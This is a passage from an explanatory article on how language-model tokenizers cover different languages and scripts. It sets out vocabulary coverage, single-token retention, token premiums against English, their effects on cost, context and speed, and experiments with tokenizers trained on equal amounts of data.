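High-resource languages have few missing letters in any of the three vocabularies. Most of the Chinese characters that Qwen3.8 splits are rare. Korean writes each syllable as one character, so there are thousands of possible characters, and some have no entry. (OpenAI's vocabularies also split some Japanese kanji and Cyrillic letters into bytes.) Coverage of medium-resource languages depends more on the developer. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash covers Arabic well but not Thai, and MiniCPM5-2B does the reverse. All three vocabularies cover Burmese, Lao and Amharic poorly.

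Bytes make up 89.4% of Kannada tokens in TinyLlama and 2.0% in Qwen3.8. The two studies used different texts, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Newer vocabularies aren't always better. MiniCPM5-2B has four times as many entries as TinyLlama, yet 65.4% of its Malayalam tokens are bytes, compared with 18.1% of TinyLlama's. One likely reason is that TinyLlama's tokenizer starts from characters, while MiniCPM5-2B's builds characters from bytes.

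The share of single-byte tokens understates how poorly the vocabulary covers the worst-covered languages. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and MiniCPM5-2B have no entries for Burmese or Lao letters, but only 54% of their Burmese tokens are single bytes. Many of the others are longer fragments of letters. The average Burmese token covers 1.47 bytes, or about half a letter.

A vocabulary can also lack some letters from a script it otherwise covers well. Bytes make up 13.4% of MiniCPM5-2B's tokens for Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet but has many letters with two accents, such as *ế*, that take three bytes each. The share is 5.6% for Ukrainian and 0.03% for Russian, perhaps because Ukrainian has letters that Russian lacks, such as *і* and *ї*.

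Shravan looked at Odia, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, and found no Odia entries in the 131,072-entry vocabulary that the French company Mistral introduced in 2024. Sarvam-m, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, uses the same vocabulary and splits a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens. Shravan also built a vocabulary of the same size from GPT-4o's. This new vocabulary has 725 Odia entries and splits the same sentence into 21 tokens.

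Even byte fallback cannot handle a few scripts. *NusaAksara* (2025), a set of tests for traditional Indonesian scripts, includes the Lampung script, which was not yet in Unicode when the tests came out, so its letters had no standard bytes for a tokenizer to use.

### Word parts

Ács (2019), in *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary*, sorted mBERT's 119,547 entries by script. About 78% were in Latin script, 12% in Cyrillic, 5% in all the Indian scripts together, 4% in Arabic script, 0.3% in Thai and 0.2% in Burmese. The categories overlap, so the shares of all scripts add up to more than 100%. Latin script had this large a share even though Google had increased the share of smaller languages in the training text.

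The vocabulary also has 9,997 single characters, each entered twice, once for the start of a word and once for later positions. These entries take up a sixth of the vocabulary. With them, mBERT can cover most letters of nearly every Indian script and still split words heavily. In Tamil, 67.3% of its tokens continue a word that an earlier token began, compared with 13.1% in English. Some rare words have entries because the training text came from Wikipedia. One of the longest is the Dutch *eenoogkreeftjessoort*, a species of copepod (a tiny crustacean).

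The Latin share was much the same in Llama 3.1's newer and slightly larger vocabulary. *NusaAksara* counts 97,272 Latin entries, or 76% of the total, plus 6,515 in Cyrillic, 3,714 in Arabic script, 1,346 in Thai and 905 in Devanagari.

*LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the entries in eleven tokenizers that contain only the letters a to z with those that contain only Devanagari characters. Nine of the tokenizers are shown here.

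| Tokenizer | All entries | a–z only | Devanagari only | a–z entries per Devanagari entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 1.5 | 64,000 | 38,977 | 3 | 13,000 |
| Phi-4 | 100,352 | 68,643 | 23 | 3,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 | 151,936 | 68,871 | 67 | 1,000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32,064 | 24,016 | 39 | 600 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 71,150 | 958 | 74 |
| Mistral NeMo | 131,072 | 70,732 | 1,530 | 46 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 108,841 | 5,667 | 19 |
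| Gemma 3 | 262,144 | 139,481 | 13,684 | 10 |
| BLOOM | 250,880 | 89,919 | 16,189 | 6 |

A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily have more Devanagari entries. Phi-4 has three times as many entries as Phi-3-mini but fewer in Devanagari. Qwen 2.5 has 67 Devanagari entries, fewer than the 128 characters in Unicode's main Devanagari block, so it cannot have an entry for every character, let alone many word parts. Gemma 3 and BLOOM have thousands of Devanagari entries.

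Computer code and every other language in Latin script also use the a–z entries. Counts by script therefore exaggerate English's share, and they can't be used to measure how well a vocabulary covers a particular Latin-script language such as Swahili. They are more informative for scripts that only one or two languages use.

Qwen has since enlarged its vocabulary. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 splits text in several languages into fewer tokens than Qwen3 did, although the gap between Latin and other scripts remains. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the average Qwen3.8 token covers 6.1 bytes of Hindi, or about two letters. The vocabulary must therefore now have many Hindi word parts. The average token covers 4.4 letters in English and less than one in Amharic.

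Coverage is also uneven among Indian languages. In Mistral's vocabulary, Shravan counted 1,569 entries with Devanagari characters, 920 with Telugu, 839 with Bengali, 204 with Gujarati, 155 with Gurmukhi and none with Odia. All nine Indian scripts together make up 4% of the entries. Sarvam-1, a model made for Indian languages, has a vocabulary about half the size, and these scripts make up 73% of it. This leaves little room for other languages, and Sarvam-1 needs 2.65 tokens per French word, compared with 1.43 for Mistral's tokenizer.

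English also stops having the most entries when other languages dominate the sample. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* compares GPT-SW3's 64,000-entry vocabulary with those of tokenizers trained on one language each. The GPT-SW3 vocabulary shares the most entries with the Swedish, Norwegian and Danish tokenizers and somewhat fewer with the English one, although English was the second-largest language in the sample. The Scandinavian languages have many words in common, so text in one probably added entries that the others also use. Icelandic, which had less text, shares the fewest entries of the five. Yet English takes about as many tokens per word as Swedish, so having fewer entries doesn't always mean that words are split into more tokens.

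Some English entries are near-duplicates. In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) point out that Gemma 2 has six entries for variants of "hello", such as the word with and without a capital letter. BPE treats each variant as a different string. Scripts without capital letters, such as Devanagari, Arabic and Thai, have fewer of these variants. Altıntaş and Raffel argue that underrepresented languages could have made better use of the near-duplicate entries. The example doesn't show how much of the vocabulary such variants take up.

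### Whole words

Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, propose a measure of how many common words a tokenizer keeps whole, the single-token retention rate:

single-token retention rate = (words that stay one token ÷ words in the list) × 100

With the ten-entry vocabulary from the first example of byte-pair encoding, the retention rate is 100% for the English words "the" and "then" and 0% for the Swahili "watu". Lists of words with the same fertility can have different retention rates. If three words in a list take one token each and a fourth takes five, their fertility is 2 and their retention rate is 75%. If all four words take two tokens each, their fertility is still 2, but their retention rate is 0%.

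Nayeem and colleagues used lists of 1,000 common English words paired with translations into German, French, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They tested the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Aya Expanse and Mistral Small. Every tokenizer kept the great majority of the English words whole, and Hindi had the lowest share of whole words in all six.

Chinese did well, especially with Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Altıntaş and Raffel report that the Chinese companies behind both models added frequent Chinese words to their vocabularies. Chinese has higher fertility than French or Spanish, at about 1.8 to 2.4 tokens per word, but fertility is unreliable for a language without spaces between words.

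For Hindi, the number of Devanagari entries limits the rate. Qwen2.5 has 67, some of which are presumably single letters, so it can keep at most 67 different Hindi words whole. Llama 3 has 958, so its limit is much higher, but these entries must also cover letters, word parts, and words in Marathi and Nepali.

The study includes no low-resource languages, but for some of them the rate can be worked out from the vocabulary. It is zero for Burmese and Lao in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and for Odia in Mistral's vocabulary, because none of their letters has an entry. Low-resource languages in Latin script can score higher by coincidence. The Swahili *wake* (his or her) is spelled like the English verb, so a vocabulary may have an entry for the whole word that comes from English text. The model then has to use the same vector for both words.

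The rate also depends on which words are on the list. Translations of common English words aren't necessarily the most common words in Hindi, and each word counts equally however often people use it. In languages with many word endings, such as Turkish or Finnish, a tokenizer may keep the dictionary form of a noun whole but split most of the forms that occur in sentences.

### Entries with little or no use

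A tokenizer may fail to use the right entries even when they are in its vocabulary. Meister and colleagues give the example of the German *Rathaus* (city hall), from *Rat* (council) and *Haus* (house). A BPE tokenizer trained mostly on English learns to join "t" and "h" very early, because many English words contain "th". It therefore joins the two letters in the middle of *Rathaus* and cannot split the word into "Rat" and "haus", even if both are in the vocabulary.

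Other entries match text that hardly ever occurs. *Training Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models with Byte-level Subwords* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counted how often mBERT's entries occur in the Wikipedias of 14 languages, leaving out entries that belong to other languages. About 30% occurred fewer than 100 times and 18% never occurred. Most of these were rare Chinese characters and rare pieces of Latin-script words. Entries added on purpose can also go unused. Shravan added 2,156 merges for Indian scripts to GPT-4o's tokenizer, and 569 of them never applied in a collection of about a billion tokens, mostly Indian-language text.

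An entry that is rare in the model's training text may also have a poorly trained vector. Bytes are much less likely to have this problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a typical byte from split characters appeared about 19 million times per trillion tokens of Qwen3.8's training data. But the same byte can be part of many letters, often in several scripts, so even a well-trained vector doesn't identify which letter the byte belongs to.

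These counts don't measure how well a model understands a language. Researchers have found that models tend to score lower on question answering in languages with more letters missing from the vocabulary, but those languages often have less training text as well.

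## Token counts for the same text in different languages

Researchers compare token counts across languages by running a tokenizer on parallel text, meaning translations of the same content. They divide each language's token count by the English count to get its token premium. *The Tokenizer Tax*, a September 2026 report by CLEAR, a research alliance for language fairness in AI, gives the example of a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam (a premium of 2) and 78 in Amharic (a premium of 6).

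Audits use hundreds or thousands of sentences and have to combine their token counts into one ratio. Suppose one sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 20 in Hindi, and another takes 40 and 60. Churchill and Skiena's method averages the two sentences' ratios, 2 and 1.5, to get 1.75. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) adds up each language's tokens before dividing, which gives 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. Adding first gives long sentences more weight, as a per-token bill would.

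Comparisons of token counts across languages often use one of three sets of translations. FLORES-200 has about 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. NTREX-128 has 1,997 sentences of English news with 128 professional translations. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is much shorter, at about 1,750 English words, but exists in about 390 languages.

Anyone can run a published tokenizer on these texts. Anthropic keeps the tokenizer of its Claude models private but offers a free service that counts the tokens in a message, including a few that the service itself adds. Serval calculated this overhead by comparing the counts for messages that contained the same text once, twice and three times. Only the text's own tokens increase with each repetition, so the comparison showed that the service adds seven tokens per message.

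### The first audits

Two studies from May 2023 applied the method to many languages, and both included the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared at the time. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) ran that tokenizer and more than a dozen others on FLORES-200. They left out any language in which more than 10% of the characters became unknown tokens, since these placeholders make a count look low. With GPT-4's tokenizer, premiums ranged from 1.48 for Portuguese to 15.05 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

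Much of the difference between languages corresponds to their scripts. Burmese, the national language of Myanmar, had a premium of 11.70. Jingpho, which is also spoken in Myanmar but uses the Latin alphabet, had a premium of only 2.35, even though it has far less digital text. Pangasinan, a regional language of the Philippines that also uses the Latin alphabet, had a premium of 1.57, slightly below that of French.

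Premiums above ten arise where the tokenizer splits letters into bytes. One Shan word for "you" is a consonant with three attached signs, which Unicode treats as four characters of three bytes each. GPT-4's tokenizer turned those twelve bytes into nine tokens, while the English "you" is one token. GPT-2's tokenizer split the four-letter Bulgarian word *защо* (why) into six tokens because two of the letters had no entry in its vocabulary. Even with a larger vocabulary, GPT-4's tokenizer needed three tokens each for more than 65% of Japanese kanji. Yet GPT-2's vocabulary had a single entry for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which probably came from the software of an online shop.

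Tokenizers built for many languages had much smaller differences in token counts. Bulgarian text needed 5.51 times as many tokens as English with RoBERTa, an English model, but only 1.16 times as many with its multilingual relative XLM-R. Shan still needed 4.43 times as many with XLM-R. NLLB, a translation model trained on the same 200 languages used in the test, reduced Shan's ratio to 1.94, and its highest ratio for any language was 2.54. Developers who plan for a language can therefore avoid most of the extra tokens. Petrov and colleagues also estimated how giving English a smaller vocabulary would affect its token counts. With only a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, English text would need about 10% more tokens, and with a tenth of it about 30% more.

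*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined what these differences meant for paying users in 22 languages. On a subset of FLORES-200, ChatGPT's tokenizer needed up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for languages in Latin script. This figure compares averages for scripts, whereas Petrov and colleagues' factor of 15 compares one language, Shan, with English. To judge whether the amount of training text explained the gaps, Ahia and colleagues ranked the languages by their size in CC100, a public collection of web text, because OpenAI had not published its training mix. Low-resource languages in Latin script often needed fewer tokens than medium-resource languages in other scripts. The amount of training text is therefore not the only cause, and *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*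 later reported a wide range of premiums among tokenizers trained on matched data.

### How far the gaps have narrowed

Norwegian's premium on the FLORES-200 translations fell over three generations of OpenAI's tokenizers. Petrov and colleagues measured 1.86 with GPT-2 and 1.56 with GPT-4, and Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, measured 1.35 with GPT-6.1, using about half as many sentences. The vocabulary also grew, from 100,277 entries in GPT-4's tokenizer to 200,019 in GPT-5's, according to a University of New Mexico teaching page. Hayase and colleagues estimate that English made up a smaller share of the text used to build the larger vocabulary. Token counts alone can't separate the effects of these two changes.

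Among six other widely spoken languages, Chinese and Arabic started with the highest premiums and gained the most:

| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| German | 2.14 | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| French | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| Italian | 2.01 | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.21 | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| Arabic | 4.40 | 3.04 | 1.43 |

The last column comes from Serval's counts on NTREX-128, and the other two come from FLORES-200. Silfverström measured premiums on both and found them only a few percentage points lower on NTREX-128, so the change of text can explain at most a small part of the fall.

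The languages with the highest premiums gained unevenly from the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Burmese fell from 16.89 to 11.70 and Shan from 18.76 to 15.05, but Odia only went from 13.38 to 12.48 and Santali, another Indian language with its own script, from 12.86 to 12.80. How such languages fare now depends on the developer, as Serval's figures for six public tokenizers show:

| Language | Gemma 3 | GPT-5 | Mistral | Llama 3 | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen3 |
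|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| French | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Wolof | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Tahitian | 2.22 | 2.08 | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 2.34 |
| Hindi | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 4.56 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 3.24 | 14.32 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 6.27 |

Mistral's tokenizer has the lowest premium for French and by far the highest for Khmer. Wolof and Tahitian, which use Latin letters, have nearly the same premium with every tokenizer.

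For Hindi, the premium falls as the number of Devanagari entries that Meister and colleagues counted rises, from 4.56 with Qwen3's 67 entries to 1.84 with Mistral's 1,530 and 1.34 with Gemma 3's 13,684. The first 1,500 or so entries removed far more tokens than the next 12,000, as Zipf's law would lead one to expect. (Qwen has enlarged its vocabulary since Qwen3, so 4.56 no longer describes its newest models.)

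Amharic, written in the Ethiopic script, has improved more slowly. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) counted tokens for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, correcting for unknown tokens. Amharic's premium reached 10 with older tokenizers and was still 6.8 with the newest commercial one. Indigenous languages of South America, which use the Latin alphabet, had premiums between 1.6 and 2.7. All seven tokenizers it tested date from 2023 and 2024, so later models may do better.

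CLEAR's audit covers about 200 languages. According to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the audit, the languages that need the most and the fewest tokens differ by a factor of 17 in one of the models. Among the 20 languages most used on the internet, the factor is between 1.5 and 5. The 17 is not directly comparable with the 15 that Petrov and colleagues found for Shan, because it may not take English as the baseline, but the gaps are still very wide in at least one model that CLEAR tested in 2026. CLEAR also found that token counts depend on a language's script as well as its number of speakers. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, needs relatively few tokens because it uses Latin letters and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that have more text online.

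### French, the Nordic languages and Ukrainian

Even languages with plenty of digital text need more tokens than English. Serval found that French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many across the six tokenizers above and the one Claude Opus 5.5 uses, where the figure was 1.45. Chinese needed fewer tokens than French on six of the seven. Among the 124 translations compared, French ranked between 9th and 24th for fewest tokens, depending on the tokenizer, while the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English. France's regional languages needed more tokens than French. On the Universal Declaration, Breton and Corsican needed about twice as many as English, and Picard and Walloon 2.5 times or more.

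A French text is also simply longer. The French translations in NTREX-128 have 18% more characters than the English originals, and Serval splits the premium accordingly:

premium = (French characters ÷ English characters) × (tokens per French character ÷ tokens per English character)

For Mistral, the premium is 1.31, the product of 1.18 for greater length and 1.11 for finer splitting, so length accounts for more of it. For Llama 3, splitting accounts for more, with a factor of 1.33 against 1.18 for length. Serval describes this breakdown as accounting, not a causal explanation, because a tokenizer can cover a longer French phrase with a single token.

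To test the effect of the training mix, Serval trained small tokenizers on 48 megabytes of European Parliament proceedings and varied only the share of French. With no French, the premium was about 1.82. With 25% French, it fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% cut French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English counts by 3.8%. A modest share of French brings most of the benefit, at least when only two languages share a vocabulary of 50,000 entries. Commercial tokenizers, by contrast, have to fit dozens of languages and computer code into one vocabulary.

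For the Nordic languages, greater length hardly comes into it. Silfverström, a co-founder of the software company Klang, sent about 3,000 sentences to the newest models of nine companies at the start of November 2026. The Swedish and Norwegian translations have the same number of characters as the English to within 0.2%, and the Finnish is 6% longer. These are the premiums for seven of the models on FLORES-200:

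| Model | Swedish | Norwegian | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

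Viking, an open model from 2024 built for Nordic text, needs only about 5% more tokens for Swedish than for English. This is good evidence that nothing in Swedish itself requires at least a third more tokens. Silfverström also found that Viking's vocabulary has almost ten times as many entries with the letters *å*, *ä* or *ö* as OpenAI's. Mistral's vocabulary has about as many of these entries as OpenAI's, but about 50% more entries with French letters such as *é* and *ç*.

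Single words are weaker evidence than whole sentences. Silfverström points out that "meeting" is one token in GPT-6.1's vocabulary, while the Swedish *mötet* is two, "mö" and "tet". But *mötet* means "the meeting", which is also two tokens in English.

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared parallel text in 25 languages, averaging over six tokenizers. Ukrainian took 2.66 tokens per word, 15% to 18% more than Polish, Czech, Slovenian and Croatian, but only 9% more than Slovak. Since these languages have similar grammar, Ovcharov suspects that the tokenizers' training samples contained too little Ukrainian text, but did not measure this. Token counts vary more between tokenizers than between Slavic languages. Ukrainian took 2.16 tokens per word with Llama 4 Maverick and 3.62 with Qwen3. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have about 128,000 vocabulary entries,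 yet the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" takes four tokens in one and eight in the other.

Ovcharov treats differences in tokens per word (fertility) as a "tax" on each language, but fertility is only a coarse guide when languages pack different amounts of meaning into a word. Finnish took 2.4 times as many tokens per word as English in this comparison, but its premium on whole texts was between 1.56 and 2.00 in Silfverström's comparison. Fertility understates the premium for French, which took about 1.24 times as many tokens per word as English, less than the lowest French premium Serval found. This is presumably because French uses more words to express the same content.

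### Price, context and speed

Companies usually charge for their models by the token, so a premium raises the price in proportion. Gemma 3's tokenizer has a French premium of 1.41, so documents that take a million tokens in English take 1.41 million in French. At $2 per million tokens, processing them costs $2.00 in English and $2.82 in French.

The same ratio reduces how much text fits in a model's context window. A 128,000-token window holds the French equivalent of 128,000 ÷ 1.41, or about 91,000, English tokens. Answers also take longer, since a model generates one token at a time. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a 500-token English answer takes 10 seconds, and its 705-token French equivalent takes 14. With Camara's premium of 6.8 for Amharic, the collection would cost $13.60, the window would hold the equivalent of about 19,000 English tokens, and the answer would take 68 seconds.

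Extra tokens slow reading less than writing, because a model can process many input tokens in parallel. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, which reads text but doesn't generate it, on the FLORES-200 sentences. The time rose linearly with the number of tokens, but from a high starting point, so Shan took almost twice as long as English with nearly 19 times as many tokens.

In long conversations, the difference in cost can grow beyond the premium. Many programs send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens in English and 7,050 in French, the tokens sent over *n* turns add up to:

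English: 5,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

French: 7,050 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

The ratio of French to English tokens stays at 1.41, but doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the gap between them. Some companies also charge more for long inputs. Serval used Google's prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 above that. The French conversation reaches the higher price on its 29th turn, twelve turns before the English one. During those twelve turns, the French user pays twice the rate for 1.41 times the tokens, or about 2.8 times as much per turn. By turn 40, the French user has spent about $17.40 and the English user $8.20, a difference of 112%. The difference shrinks to 51% by turn 80 because both users then pay the higher rate. These figures assume no discount for text the model has already read, though many programs can get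 one by storing that text between turns.

Charging by the character instead of by the token would still make some languages more expensive for the same content, because scripts differ in how much one character expresses. Petrov and colleagues found that Burmese, Shan and Tok Pisin, which is written in Latin letters, need more than four times as many characters as Cantonese for the same content. Ahia and colleagues add that speakers of the more expensive languages are often less able to afford the service.

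The effect on energy is harder to derive from a token count. In the standard design, the number of operations in attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to each other, grows with the square of the text's length in tokens, so a premium of 1.41 would roughly double it. But attention is only part of the computation, and many models use variants that need fewer operations or store earlier results, so Serval draws no conclusion about energy use.

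### How much the ratio depends on the text and on English

The choice of text affects the result, sometimes by a lot. In the same study and with the same tokenizers, Tahitian had a premium of 2.08 to 2.36 on news and 2.5 or more on the Universal Declaration. Serval treats the Declaration figures as order-of-magnitude estimates because the Declaration is a single document and nobody checked that the translations match sentence by sentence. The same caution applies to Camara's audit. Translations of the same sentence can also differ in length, and FLORES-200 contains many English names and institutions, which Petrov and colleagues think may favour English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) tests explanations of programming errors instead of general prose because these explanations mix code and English error names with ordinary sentences.

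The ranking of tokenizers by tokens per word is more stable across texts than the size of the gaps. Ovcharov ran six tokenizers on Ukrainian news and Wikipedia articles. All six needed more tokens per word for Wikipedia, but their ranking was the same for both.

Token counts are usually compared with English because most developers start from it, but the ratios change when another language is the reference. CamemBERT, a model for French, needs 1.20 times as many tokens for English as for French, and 1.59 times as many for Catalan, even though Catalan is much closer to French. English also came closest to parity with the target language in the German and Vietnamese models that Petrov and colleagues tested, probably because web pages in other languages contain a good deal of English. Even MuRIL, Google's model for Indian languages, needs fewer tokens for English than for any of those languages,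 although Nepali, Bengali and Tamil come within 6%.

A language's premium also falls when the tokenizer splits English into more tokens. The tokenizer that Serval trained on French alone had a French premium of about 0.75, mostly for this reason. Camara found that a vocabulary built from Portuguese lowers the premium by about 24% for Guarani and Quechua, and some of that drop could also come from a higher token count for English.

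Premiums therefore can't show which tokenizer costs less to use. Claude's French premium of 1.45 is lower than Llama 3's 1.58, but Claude's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than Llama 3's in every language Serval tested on it. On NTREX-128, Claude's tokenizer produces 84,000 tokens for the English sentences and 122,000 for the French, while Llama 3's produces roughly 53,000 and 84,000. To find the cheaper service, a user has to multiply each service's token count for an actual document by its price per token.

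A premium also does not measure how much accuracy a language loses. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tokenizer tests, cautions that its fairness measures reflect costs, not differences in ability between languages. Serval notes that other researchers have linked heavier splitting to lower accuracy in 16 African languages, but showing such a link requires test scores as well as token counts.

A premium can reduce accuracy by filling up the context window. In 2023 ChatGPT could handle 4,096 tokens, including its answer. Ahia and colleagues asked it to summarise news articles and included worked examples in the prompt. For most Telugu and Amharic articles, not even one example fitted. Examples improved ChatGPT's scores in most of the languages where they did fit, so it probably lost some accuracy in Telugu and Amharic without them. BLOOMZ, a multilingual open model, gained nothing from the examples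 and sometimes did much worse with them. A window of 128,000 tokens has room for several examples even in Amharic, so a high premium now matters more for long documents and conversations.

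## Tokenizers trained on equal amounts of data

The published tokenizers compared so far differ in training text, vocabulary size and method, so their token counts can't show how much of a language's extra token count comes from English having more training text and how much from the language itself. A cleaner test is to train a separate tokenizer for each language on the same amount of text. If unequal amounts of training text were the only cause, a Burmese tokenizer would need about as many tokens for a Burmese text as an English tokenizer needs for the English translation.

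For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), Catherine Arnett, Tyler Chang and colleagues trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers for 97 languages. Each language got 300 megabytes of text, the amount available for the language with the least. In the main comparison, they trained BPE and Unigram tokenizers with seven vocabulary sizes, from 16,384 to 114,688 entries, and counted the tokens each one produced on the FLORES-200 translations in its own language. Comparing these totals is equivalent to comparing token premiums. They trained no language models, so the results cover how tokenizers split text but not accuracy.

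The totals still varied widely between languages at every vocabulary size, with both methods. English had some of the lowest totals. Cebuano, Luxembourgish, Maltese, Burmese, Khmer, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese each had the highest total at one or more vocabulary sizes. Unequal shares of text are therefore not the only cause of token premiums.

A megabyte of text holds more content in some languages than in others, so the researchers trained a second set of tokenizers on text scaled by each language's byte premium. A language with a premium of 2, for example, got 600 megabytes. The scaling made no measurable difference to the totals.

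### How much unequal shares explain

Languages in Latin script had significantly higher token totals than languages in Cyrillic or the less common scripts, whereas the opposite is usually true with commercial tokenizers. Bytes per character had no significant effect on the totals at most vocabulary sizes, although BPE has to use merges to build multi-byte letters. Those merges probably matter little when one language has at least 16,384 entries to itself. The heavy splitting of Georgian or Telugu in commercial tokenizers therefore seems to come mainly from a shortage of entries, and much less from their scripts.

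That shortage can have a large effect, as it does for Burmese. From the single-language results, the researchers predict that separate English, Georgian and Burmese tokenizers could each encode the test sentences in 52,000 tokens if their vocabularies were different sizes. In GPT-4's shared tokenizer, Burmese needed 11.7 times as many tokens as English.

English dominance only partly explains the shortage. A shared vocabulary is also small for the number of languages it serves. Giving each of the 97 languages 32,768 entries would take nearly 3.2 million entries before removing duplicates, while the largest vocabularies in current use have about 260,000.

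### Features that go with high token counts

The researchers then looked for features of a language or its text that predict its token total. They report R², the share of the variation between languages that a straight-line fit accounts for. An R² of 0 means the feature predicts nothing, and an R² of 1 means it predicts the totals exactly.

| Feature | R² with 65,536 entries | R² with 262,144 entries |
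|---|---|---|
| Data similarity (tokens that occur in both training and test text, divided by vocabulary size) | 0.239 | 0.442 |
| Average length of the tokens in the test text | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Proportion of spaces in the test text | 0.157 | 0.247 |
| Characters needed for the same content, relative to English | 0.088 | 0.079 |
| Bytes per character | 0.030 (not significant) | 0.043 |
| Number of distinct speech sounds | 0.000 (not significant) | 0.000 (not significant) |

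At the smaller size, the R² values of the top three features add up to 0.564, but a fit that uses all three has an R² of only 0.297 because the features largely account for the same variation. That fit leaves about 70% of the differences between languages unexplained.

Token length is close to a restatement of the result, since

tokens = characters ÷ average characters per token

If all translations had the same number of characters, token length would predict the totals perfectly. The more informative finding is that the average length of the entries in the vocabulary predicts almost nothing (an R² of 0.020). A tokenizer with a high total may have plenty of long entries that the test sentences rarely use. (The study's summary table labels the 0.168 as the length of vocabulary entries, but its text and full results give that figure for the tokens in the test sentences.)

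Spaces matter because most tokenizers can't merge text across them. One FLORES-200 sentence, about a printable medical chip, has 44 words in Scottish Gaelic, 43 in English and 28 in Finnish. Each word needs at least one token, so the Gaelic sentence needs at least 44 tokens and the Finnish one at least 28, however large the vocabulary. This limit should matter more as the vocabulary grows and more words become single tokens. The results fit this, with the R² for spaces rising steadily from 0.019 with 16,384 vocabulary entries to 0.247 with 262,144.

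### Training on translated text

Data similarity had the highest R², which suggests that some languages do badly because their training text is poor or unlike the test sentences. To test this, the researchers chose the seven languages with the highest token totals and trained new tokenizers on parallel text, using 300 megabytes in each language and the same amount of matching English. The totals fell by only about 1% on average. Most of the drop came from the smallest vocabulary, where the new tokenizers produced about 5,500 fewer tokens. With 65,536 entries the difference was 225 tokens, and with 262,144 the new tokenizers produced slightly more.

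The similarity measure counts how many different tokens from the vocabulary appear in the test text, and the researchers acknowledge that it may partly measure the variety of tokens a language uses. A tokenizer that keeps many words whole would tend to use a wide variety of tokens and also need fewer tokens overall, so the measure could correlate with the totals without causing them.

The new training text also didn't significantly increase the similarity measure (p = 0.119), so the experiment is a weak test of the effect of data similarity. It is still good evidence that differences in content between the training texts aren't the main problem for these seven languages.

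### One vocabulary size for all, or one for each language

Larger vocabularies lowered the totals but did not bring languages closer together. The spread with the largest vocabulary was not significantly different from the spread with the smallest. Each language's total falls along its own curve, which flattens as the vocabulary grows. An invented example shows what this means for two languages:

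| Vocabulary size | Tokens in language A | Tokens in language B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 60,000 | 68,000 | 1.13 |
| 64,000 | 53,000 | 60,000 | 1.13 |
| 256,000 | 50,000 | 56,000 | 1.12 |

Whenever A and B have vocabularies of the same size, B needs 12% or 13% more tokens than A. But if A gets 16,000 vocabulary entries and B gets 64,000, both need 60,000 tokens.

The researchers did the same for real languages. They fitted a curve to each language's token totals, used it to estimate the vocabulary size that should reach a target total, and trained a tokenizer of that size. With a target of 56,000 tokens, the variance between languages was about 15% of what it was among tokenizers with equal vocabulary sizes. This is the study's best evidence that the vocabulary size a language needs matters as well as its share of the text, because the amount of text stayed the same and only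 the vocabulary size changed.

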